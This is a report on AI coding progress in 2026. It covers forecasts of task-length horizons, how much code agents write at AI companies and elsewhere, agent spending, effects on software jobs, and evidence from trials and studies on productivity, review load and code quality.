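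The record so far is mixed. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared growth in the 80% horizon with two versions of their AI 2027 forecast (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. Across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August, their estimate of this overall pace had risen to between 70% and 90%.

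In a later comment, titotal wrote that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year and the AI 2027 curve had not. That was a fair description of the published graph. But extrapolating METR's headline rate of one doubling every seven months has since turned out to give a figure five times too low for November 2026. The faster exponential, with a doubling every four months, held up.

### Which way people erred

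Forecasts of other measures have not been consistently too high or too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of them were early in their careers and expected rapid progress.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 81% |
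| Cybench (security challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Respondents made their biggest benchmark error on a test of hacking. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because of the scrutiny these would bring, so part of the error was about the companies' behaviour rather than the models' ability.

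Forecasters were furthest off on revenue, measured as December's sales multiplied by 12. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion, which was still far too low. Cotra, who came third of the 421, also underestimated revenue but slightly overestimated most benchmark scores. She noted that this was the opposite of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI is.

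In 2025, this group's forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. In 2026, most forecasts of the time horizon were too low. Adding a fixed margin to forecasts can't correct for errors like these.

### Forecasts for 2027

The simplest forecasts extrapolate the trend. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, last updated in March 2026, projected month-long tasks in 2029 if task length doubles every seven months, and possibly in 2027 on the faster trend. If task length doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026, it would reach a month of work in about July 2027, roughly half a year earlier than if it doubled every seven months from the same point.

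The AI Futures Project now relies less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained in August that nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They preferred coding uplift, the factor *u* by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the time until uplift reaches a target *U* is

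*d* · log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20, the uplift expected from an Automated Coder. Reaching that target would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. After combining several methods, the three authors gave median dates for it of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The latest date was Lifland's, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

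Less than three months later, the group had moved its forecasts much earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies chose to slow down substantially. Once that exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

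Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI multiplies the company's pace by about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Simple extrapolations from the new evidence put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The median arrival date was February 2027 in the model's simulations that matched the 1.7 speedup, and later in those that also matched a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026.

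The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They draw heavily on METR's assessment, Anthropic's surveys of its own staff and Anthropic's records of automated work. The factor of 1.7 also depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. Such measures are uncertain. In February the authors judged AI's contribution to software research to be behind the pace of AI 2027, and in November they judged it to be five months ahead.

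The group's forecast dates have also quickly moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, his median was November 2027. Such revisions can mean that earlier forecasts gave too little weight to rapid progress, or that forecasters overreact to the newest result, as Cotra probably did in March.

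The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied a sharp slowdown instead. The median expert thought AI was as likely as not to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Experts expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, so reaching eight hours in 2030 would mean only 1.2 doublings in more than three years. These medians come from separate questions and may not be consistent with each other, but METR's data since 2019 show no growth nearly that slow. METR's November results imply a horizon of 4 to 10 hours at 80% success, so AI may already have reached the level that experts expected in 2030.

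### Forecasts of different things

Forecasts that seem opposed often predict different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The same researchers could therefore seem to expect fast or slow change, depending on the question.

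The time horizon also depends on the kind of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that by 1 March the best public models already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An agent can write tests for such a task and then keep improving its program until they pass, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result.

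Greenblatt gave AI agents two projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research problem, where progress depended more on good ideas, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Greenblatt had expected the horizon on easily checked tasks to be four times METR's figure, but now put it at about 20 times. He also nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

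By contrast, OpenAI's October success rates imply a 50% horizon of just over two hours on the tasks its researchers delegate. Forecasts of 400 hours and 15 hours for December 2027 could both be right if the first referred to METR's tasks and the second to delegated work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable it is. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such obstacles as permanent, and ask how institutions could test drugs faster while still serving their purpose.

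Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. The argument is about what organisations do with the models, so a horizon of 400 hours in December 2027 would not refute it. Revenue is a better test. The combined revenue of the three companies in the 2025 survey grew almost fivefold that year, which shows that customers can start paying for AI very quickly, though they may not have reorganised their work around it.

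Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. Greenblatt's experience gives this some support, since he found that models' judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability as agents.

Their argument applies least well to AI companies, which have the money, the staff and a strong incentive to reorganise around each new model. Hospitals and banks, by contrast, must also satisfy regulators and cautious customers. AI research could therefore speed up well before the wider economy does, in which case the AI Futures Project and Kapoor and colleagues would both be partly right.

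### A forecast that can be scored

Many forecasts are too vague to test. For example, Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027 (Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*). People can agree on everything a model has done and still disagree about whether it meets that description.

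Even a more specific prediction can be hard to judge. Cotra predicted that in 2026 AI would not be able to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. That summer she decided the prediction had clearly failed, but when she later scored it for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous.

Conditions can also keep a forecast from being counted as wrong. The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, people could argue about whether Anthropic's delay to its next model was substantial, and so whether the forecast failed.

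A forecast of the time horizon for the end of 2027 would need to settle several details in advance:

- **The models.** It should cover public models released by 31 December 2027 and allow METR a fixed period, such as two months, to publish its measurements. A forecast for internal models would need a separate question.
- **The test.** It should name METR's November 2026 suite, the success rate and the token budget. If METR replaces the suite, it should run some older models on the new one, so that a change of tasks doesn't count as growth.
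- **The limit of measurement.** If METR can say only that a horizon exceeds some length, the forecast needs a rule for scoring that result. Otherwise, the fastest growth would be the hardest to score.
- **The probabilities.** Ranges such as 80 to 160 hours and 160 to 320 hours each cover one doubling. The probabilities should include the chance of a deliberate slowdown instead of assuming there won't be one.

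Delegated work needs a separate forecast, such as a forecast of the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents will finish without help in October 2027. OpenAI would have to score the 2027 sessions with the same classifier it used in 2026 and publish the mix of tasks, so that a shift towards easier work isn't mistaken for progress.

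## How much code do AI systems write now, and what would another year add?

A time horizon measures how hard a task agents can finish, not how much code they write. The amount they write has grown about eightfold at one AI company and by less than a third at ordinary firms.

### AI's share of new code

AI writes most of the new code at the leading AI companies. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code that Anthropic merged into its code base, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (*Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, EconoTimes, 2026).

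Developers elsewhere report lower shares of AI-written code. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found a share of 47% in its 2026 survey (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers.

| Figure | AI's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | over 80% | New production code merged at the company |
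| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code, subject to engineers' approval |
| JetBrains survey, 2026 | 47% | New code, from developers' answers |
| Sonar survey, for 2025 | 42% | Code that AI wrote or significantly helped with, by respondents' own estimates |

Sonar's definition is the broadest, because it includes code that a person wrote with substantial AI help. EconoTimes points out that none of these figures measures the share for the whole industry.

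AI's share of code also doesn't measure how much code is produced. If AI's share is *s*, the total is 1/(1 − *s*) times what people write. If Google's engineers kept writing as many lines as before, the rise in AI's share from 50% to 75% would have doubled the company's output of code. If AI instead wrote what engineers used to write, the total may not have changed.

*Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) also reports Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer, which does measure volume. If engineers still typed as much code by hand as they did before the rise, AI's share would be seven-eighths, or 87.5%. It would be higher if they typed less. Either share is consistent with "more than 80%".

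The rise at ordinary firms has been far smaller than eightfold. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of about 300 million events such as code changes and meetings. It compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised lines of code added by 30%, commits (saved changes) by 20% and pull requests (changes proposed for review) by 23%. Older assistants, which mostly suggest code as a person types, had smaller effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

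These percentages are averages over whole firms, including staff who never used the tools. The data also end a month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so they cover very little work by models with a horizon of half a day or more. The effect is probably larger today, but the study doesn't show by how much.

### Changes on public platforms

More recent data come from GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code. *The Customer Is the Builder* counted 16.46 million public commits there in September 2026 that credited an AI tool, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. That is one doubling every 2.8 months, faster than METR's time horizon doubles.

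Some of this growth may come from more people leaving in the line that credits the AI tool. That line is optional, so the count misses a lot of AI-written code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 87% of the credited commits, so the series largely tracks one product. A project that has been copied can also be counted twice.

Total activity has grown much more slowly. In the first quarter of 2026, developers made 80% more pushes (uploads of one or more commits) than a year earlier, whereas pushes had previously grown by about 15% a year. They also created 67% more public repositories over twelve months than in the twelve before. Growth has similarly sped up in registries of reusable packages. The number of new packages for the language Rust grew by 19% a year between ChatGPT's release and February 2025, when the first coding agents appeared, and has grown by 123% a year since.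 For Python, annual growth rose from 1% to 23%. Spam and changes in the registries' rules may explain part of this.

### A million lines from a small team

The clearest example of high volume comes from OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers started a new internal product from an empty repository in late August 2025 and had Codex, the company's coding agent, write all the code. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but no other team built the same product by hand for comparison.

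The engineers averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day, which implies about 430 days of work in total. Over five months, that is an average team of about four people, probably because the team was still growing towards its later size of seven. They added about 2,300 lines per engineer per day, or about 670 per pull request.

Those lines include the product as well as tests, documentation, release settings, internal tools and the scripts that manage the repository, all written by Codex. In some cases Codex rewrote functions that a public library already offered, because the team found this easier than working around a library whose behaviour the agent couldn't inspect. A project that used the library would do the same job with fewer lines.

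A lot of work can also produce few lines of code. OpenAI has described a run in which Codex worked for seven hours and more than 200 turns of testing to produce a change of about 500 lines. The average pull request from Lopopolo's team has more lines than that.

The Craft suite, by contrast, is an open-source attempt to recreate 12 well-known applications, including Photoshop and Excel. It grew to 2.6 million lines in its first 12 days of public history, and at least 61% of the commits credited an AI. According to the project's own roadmaps, the typical application is 50% ready for real work. The suite has more than twice as many lines as Lopopolo's product, but that doesn't show which is more useful.

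OpenAI lists lines of code changed as one of the outputs in its November report on research. That count normally rises whenever an agent adds, rewrites or deletes code. In September, OpenAI had warned that the amount of code its researchers generate is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress.

### Agent-hours and spending

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. In mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Until June, they had worked fewer total hours than humans. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, stresses that the figure does not mean 3.1 times the output. OpenAI adds up the hours of all agents running at once, including those that other agents start, so an agent that monitors a training run overnight adds many hours even though it may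 not change any code.

The Rundown AI reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, equivalent to almost two agents running around the clock for each person. At the peak of an average day, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once.

Spending rose faster than running time. In mid-August, the median researcher's daily use came to more than $600 at customer prices, and use at the 90th percentile came to more than $7,000. The median reached $2,400 in October.

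Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of median spending up to August. Spending was near zero in February, reached about $150 in June, then climbed steeply from late July. Willison guesses that researchers got access then to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model raised spending, although one might expect it to need fewer attempts and so cost less.

Median spending quadrupled between mid-August and October, while average agent-hours rose by a factor of about 1.8. A median and an average are not strictly comparable, but these figures suggest that each agent-hour became more expensive, either because researchers chose costlier models or because agents used more tokens per hour. Spending therefore overstates the growth in work, as line counts can.

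Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of researchers' use has recently doubled about every month, which matches the rise from $600 to $2,400. That can't last another year, because twelve more doublings would take the median to almost $10 million per researcher per day.

OpenAI's researchers are also far from typical customers. Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). At $2,400 per person per day for 250 working days, that would cover only about 57,000 people.

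### Why a longer horizon does not raise volume in proportion

AI systems can write a huge volume of code without a long time horizon. Lopopolo's team began with GPT-5, whose horizon METR measured at between two and three and a half hours. The engineers got a million lines out of it by breaking large goals into small pieces and handing them over one after another.

A longer horizon also doesn't create demand for more code. Suppose a company wants software that would take people 1,000 hours to write. Agents that can handle 10-hour tasks would need 100 assignments to write it, while agents that can handle 100-hour tasks would need 10. The company gets the same software either way, but with fewer assignments it spends less effort dividing up the work, explaining each piece and putting the results together.

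That saving can still raise volume where people's time is the limit. If an engineer needs half an hour to specify and check a four-hour task, an eight-hour day is enough for 16 tasks, or 64 hours' worth of work. If 40-hour tasks become possible and each takes two hours to specify and check, the engineer can manage four a day, or 160 hours' worth. The tasks are ten times longer and the volume rises 2.5 times. With four hours of specifying and checking per task, it would rise only 1.25 times. (The numbers are invented, but Lopopolo does call human time and attention the team's one truly scarce resource.)

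When AI systems can do longer tasks alone, people can also give them jobs they couldn't hand over before because the work doesn't divide well into shorter tasks. This may affect what people build more than how many lines of code they produce.

Between February 2025 and February 2026, the longest measured horizon for AI systems rose about twelvefold, from one hour to 12. Public pushes to GitHub rose only 1.8-fold over almost the same period. Part of the difference is due to delay, because most programmers had not yet changed how they work. Pushes are also only a rough measure of how much code is written.

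### What cheaper inference buys

Price has a more direct effect. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of coding has at times fallen faster. On a test called Aider, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the exercises cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, a 39-fold fall in eight months.

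If the price falls 13-fold in a year, work that costs $600 a day now would cost about $46. A researcher who kept spending $600 a day could buy 13 times as much of it. Actual spending would depend on elasticity, which is how strongly demand responds to price. If the amount of work rises by a factor of 13^*e*, where *e* is the elasticity, spending changes by a factor of 13^(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity | Amount of work | Daily spending |
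|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | $46 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | $166 |
| 1 | 13 times | $600 |
| 1.5 | 47 times | $2,163 |

In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) expects cheaper and better models to increase demand strongly, because they make it worthwhile to fix processes that once took too much specialist time. Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer, so this is also an argument for buying the company's products, but its own researchers do respond this way. Non-programmers add to demand too. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding.

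The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of ability, though, and people often move to the newest model instead of buying last year's more cheaply. Some use the saving for harder tasks and more checking rather than more code. In any case, large jobs are already cheap. Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rewrote a program called gotree, in several programming languages, for $100 to $400. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR pays its testers, that would buy one to eight hours of a professional's time, so the model's price no longer prevents people from doing jobs like this.

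The world's output of code is therefore unlikely to rise tenfold by December 2027, even if the horizon does. If public activity keeps growing at its early-2026 rate, it will roughly double in a year, and it could triple if ordinary firms start to use agents as AI companies do. At the AI companies, AI's share of the code has little room left to rise, so AI's output there can grow much further only if the total amount of code grows.

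### Building software instead of buying it

Cheaper programming could also change who writes software. A company that needs a screen recorder has normally paid for a subscription, because hiring developers to make one would cost far more. *The Customer Is the Builder* sets out when that choice changes. Building is cheaper over a given period if

implementation + checking + migration + hosting + upkeep + expected cost of failures

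comes to less than

price + integration + administration + cost of being tied to the vendor,

after an allowance for things that are hard to price, such as trust and convenience.

Agents mainly reduce the first item. Suppose 20 people use a screen recorder at $15 a month each, or $3,600 a year. An agent writes a replacement for $400, and an engineer paid $75 an hour spends 20 hours checking it and two hours a month maintaining it. The first year costs $400 + $1,500 + $1,800 = $3,700, slightly more than the subscription. A 13-fold fall in the price of inference would save only $369. Each later year costs $1,800, half the price of the subscription, though a failure at a bad moment could wipe out the saving. Whether customers switch therefore depends mostly on how much of the checking and maintenance agents can take over.

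In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, 32% of the 1,719 respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the function with coding agents. The survey didn't measure how much money was involved or whether the tools built in-house worked.

The change looks smaller among developers. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 77.3% of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house make small scripts and 63.0% make internal tools for their team, but only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their percentages do not conflict.

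National statistics show no shift from buying software to building it in-house. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But statisticians value in-house software by what developers earn. If the same staff build twice as much with agents, the measured value stays the same, so this series is badly suited to detecting a shift. The data also end before the 2026 models were released.

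Vendors may have to cut prices before they lose customers, because a buyer who could credibly build a replacement can bargain. Narrow tools are the most at risk of being replaced. The researchers found six open-source alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, and all of them appeared after February 2025. Products that hold shared data or carry legal responsibility are harder to replace.

### Programmers' jobs

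Whether agents reduce the number of programmers depends on both productivity and demand for software. If each programmer produces 1.5 times as much software and customers want 1.2 times as much, employers need 20% fewer programmers. If customers want twice as much, employers need a third more programmers.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment after firms adopted agents, and their estimates rule out a drop of more than 2.9% in all staff or 13.8% in engineers. This fits their finding that finished work rose by 12% at most, since a firm that gets 30% more code but little more finished software still needs nearly as many people. Because the study compares firms that adopted agents at different times, it would miss any effect that reached all firms at once.

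American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, 1.7% fewer than at the November 2022 peak. That total includes salespeople and managers and leaves out the many programmers who work in other industries.

Job advertisements have fallen much further. The job site Indeed's index of postings for software developers stood at 233.9 in February 2022, 142.5 when ChatGPT came out that November, and 78.3 in October 2026. Almost three-fifths of the fall came before ChatGPT. Postings have also risen by 16% since January 2025, the period in which coding agents spread, which is hard to reconcile with agents already replacing programmers in large numbers. Interest rates and American tax rules for software development changed over the same years, so the index can't show how much AI has raised or lowered postings.

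Freelancers may be more exposed. In the latest quarter that *The Customer Is the Builder* covers, the marketplace Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and its managers partly blamed AI for weak demand in the work most exposed to automation. Upwork, a competitor, lost 4.1% of its active clients. Both sites sell many services besides programming.

The evidence on beginners is thinner, but the Utah researchers cite a 2026 study by Westby and colleagues that found a weaker market for junior software roles in job postings. AI could plausibly affect beginners first, because agents are best at the short, well-specified tasks that companies have traditionally given to new staff. But general caution about hiring would also hurt people without experience, and job postings alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

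The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, and few employers have agents or budgets like OpenAI's. If other companies come to value agents as highly, they can stop hiring junior staff before they lay anyone off, so entry-level postings would probably fall well before total employment does.

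## Does more code mean more working software?

In Chen and Stratton's study, agents raised the amount of code far more than the amount of finished work. Writing code is only one stage of changing software. People also decide what to build, then review, test, release and maintain the code. If agents speed up only the writing, the other stages take as long as before.

### How much faster writing can help

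Suppose a change takes ten hours of people's time: 1.5 hours to decide what to do, 4 to write the code, 1.5 to review it, 1 to test it, half an hour to release it and 1.5 to maintain it. If writing becomes ten times faster, it takes 24 minutes and the whole change takes 6.4 hours, which is 1.56 times as fast. Even if writing took no time at all, six hours would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.67. In general, if a stage makes up a share *p* of the work and becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes

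1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

times faster, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Larger gains require agents to speed up the other stages too.

| What agents speed up | Hours left | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, 10 times | 6.4 | 1.6 times |
| Writing, 10 times; reviewing, testing and releasing, 3 times | 4.4 | 2.3 times |
| The same, plus maintaining, 3 times | 3.4 | 2.9 times |
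| Everything except deciding, 10 times | 2.35 | 4.3 times |

These shares are invented, and the first version may be a smaller part of the work over a program's whole life. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by Boehm that puts maintenance at around 70% of software's total cost. But maintenance also involves writing code, so agents can speed up part of it.

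Agents have made less progress on deciding what to do. OpenAI researchers used agents more at every stage of their work between January and August 2026, but rarely used them for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Faster writing can even delay changes that have to wait for a reviewer. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random, a change spends an average of 1/(capacity − arrivals) in review. If reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and 90 arrive, the average is a tenth of a week. If 99 arrive, it rises to a week. Above 100, the queue keeps growing until people write less, review less carefully or let machines do some of the reviewing.

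### From lines of code to releases

The gain from AI tools shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of the AI tools they used between 2022 and 2026. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately.

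| Measure | Output after adopting autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Other changes over the years could look like effects of AI, so the researchers also applied their method to ordinary coding tools as a check. Release counts may understate the gain, since a project can put more changes into each release.

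Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at only 0.25. If both count equally and both start at 1, the result is

*Y* = (½ · *X*⁻³ + ½ · *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the output of the previous stage and *H* is human effort. With *H* unchanged, doubling *X* raises *Y* by 21%, and multiplying *X* by ten raises it by only 26%. Almost all of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. After that, only more human effort or automation of the next stage helps much.

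Releasing more software doesn't necessarily mean that people use more of it. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience.

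The new applications may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, such as a tool that saves ten employees an hour a day but never appears in an app store.

### Productivity trials

Studies like this one depend on people who chose to use AI. A randomised trial avoids that problem, and METR ran the best-known one in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

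That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

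METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the trial had become hard to run. More developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Some also ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long each task had taken.

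*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to allow for the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimates a 20% speed-up, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and the median estimate of the value of their work with AI was 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the measure. Looking back, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

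Large samples of company records fall between the trials and the surveys. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. They estimate that engineers who started using Claude Code or Copilot CLI, a similar agent, merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. These engineers already had access to AI in their editors, so the 24% is on top of any gain from those tools.

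The gain can be larger when conditions are good. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company did not limit the use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

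The company reached its target in the tenth month, when output per developer was 2.09 times the earlier level. But the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, adjusting for company-wide trends, and could attribute only a 1.46-fold rise to the developer's own use of the tools. The rest of the rise occurred across the whole company at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it came from AI.

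The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The average effect of adopting AI was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be chance. A bank whose main systems are decades old should therefore expect a smaller effect than a young software company.

### Who reviews the extra code

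At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped by changing how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

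There was no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these coarse measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while new features rose 2.1-fold. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

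*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation with even faster growth, where AI-written code was projected to rise from about four million lines a year to 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. One interviewee there said they didn't know what the extra code was worth and thought its volume should be a warning sign, not a target. The paper also notes that a developer who looks faster may be creating review and maintenance work for colleagues.

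### Defects, rework and duplicated code

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five AI agents with 4,027 by people and checked which ones projects reverted (undid) within 90 days of merging. Projects reverted 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, an agent designed to work on its own. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were too close to the human rate to tell apart.

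The differences between agents may partly reflect the tasks people gave them. The data also end in July 2025, before GPT-5 was released, so they are weak evidence of the quality of code from current models.

Another measure of quality is how soon someone changes the code again. Published studies disagree about how AI code compares with human code on this measure, and Rahman and colleagues show that much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. They followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. The analyses almost never showed that code from human-supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, was changed sooner than human code.

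The result for Devin depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated each line as independent evidence, people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. That was true in only three analyses after the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. Programmers may also leave code alone because they are afraid of breaking it, so long survival doesn't prove quality.

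The evidence is clearer that agents make code more complicated. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) measures cognitive complexity, which reflects how hard the code's logic is to follow, and adjusts for the amount of code. After projects adopted agents, complexity rose by 35% in those new to AI tools and by 43% in those that already used AI in their editors. In the first group, warnings from an automatic code checker also rose by 18%, and duplicated lines rose by 8%, though the increase in duplicated lines could be chance.

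The first group also produced 36% more commits after adopting agents. In the projects that already used AI, the code became more complicated, but commits and lines of code did not rise significantly.

Recent figures on outages come mainly from companies with something to sell. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for monitoring engineering teams. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents (failures such as outages) per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual developers' productivity.

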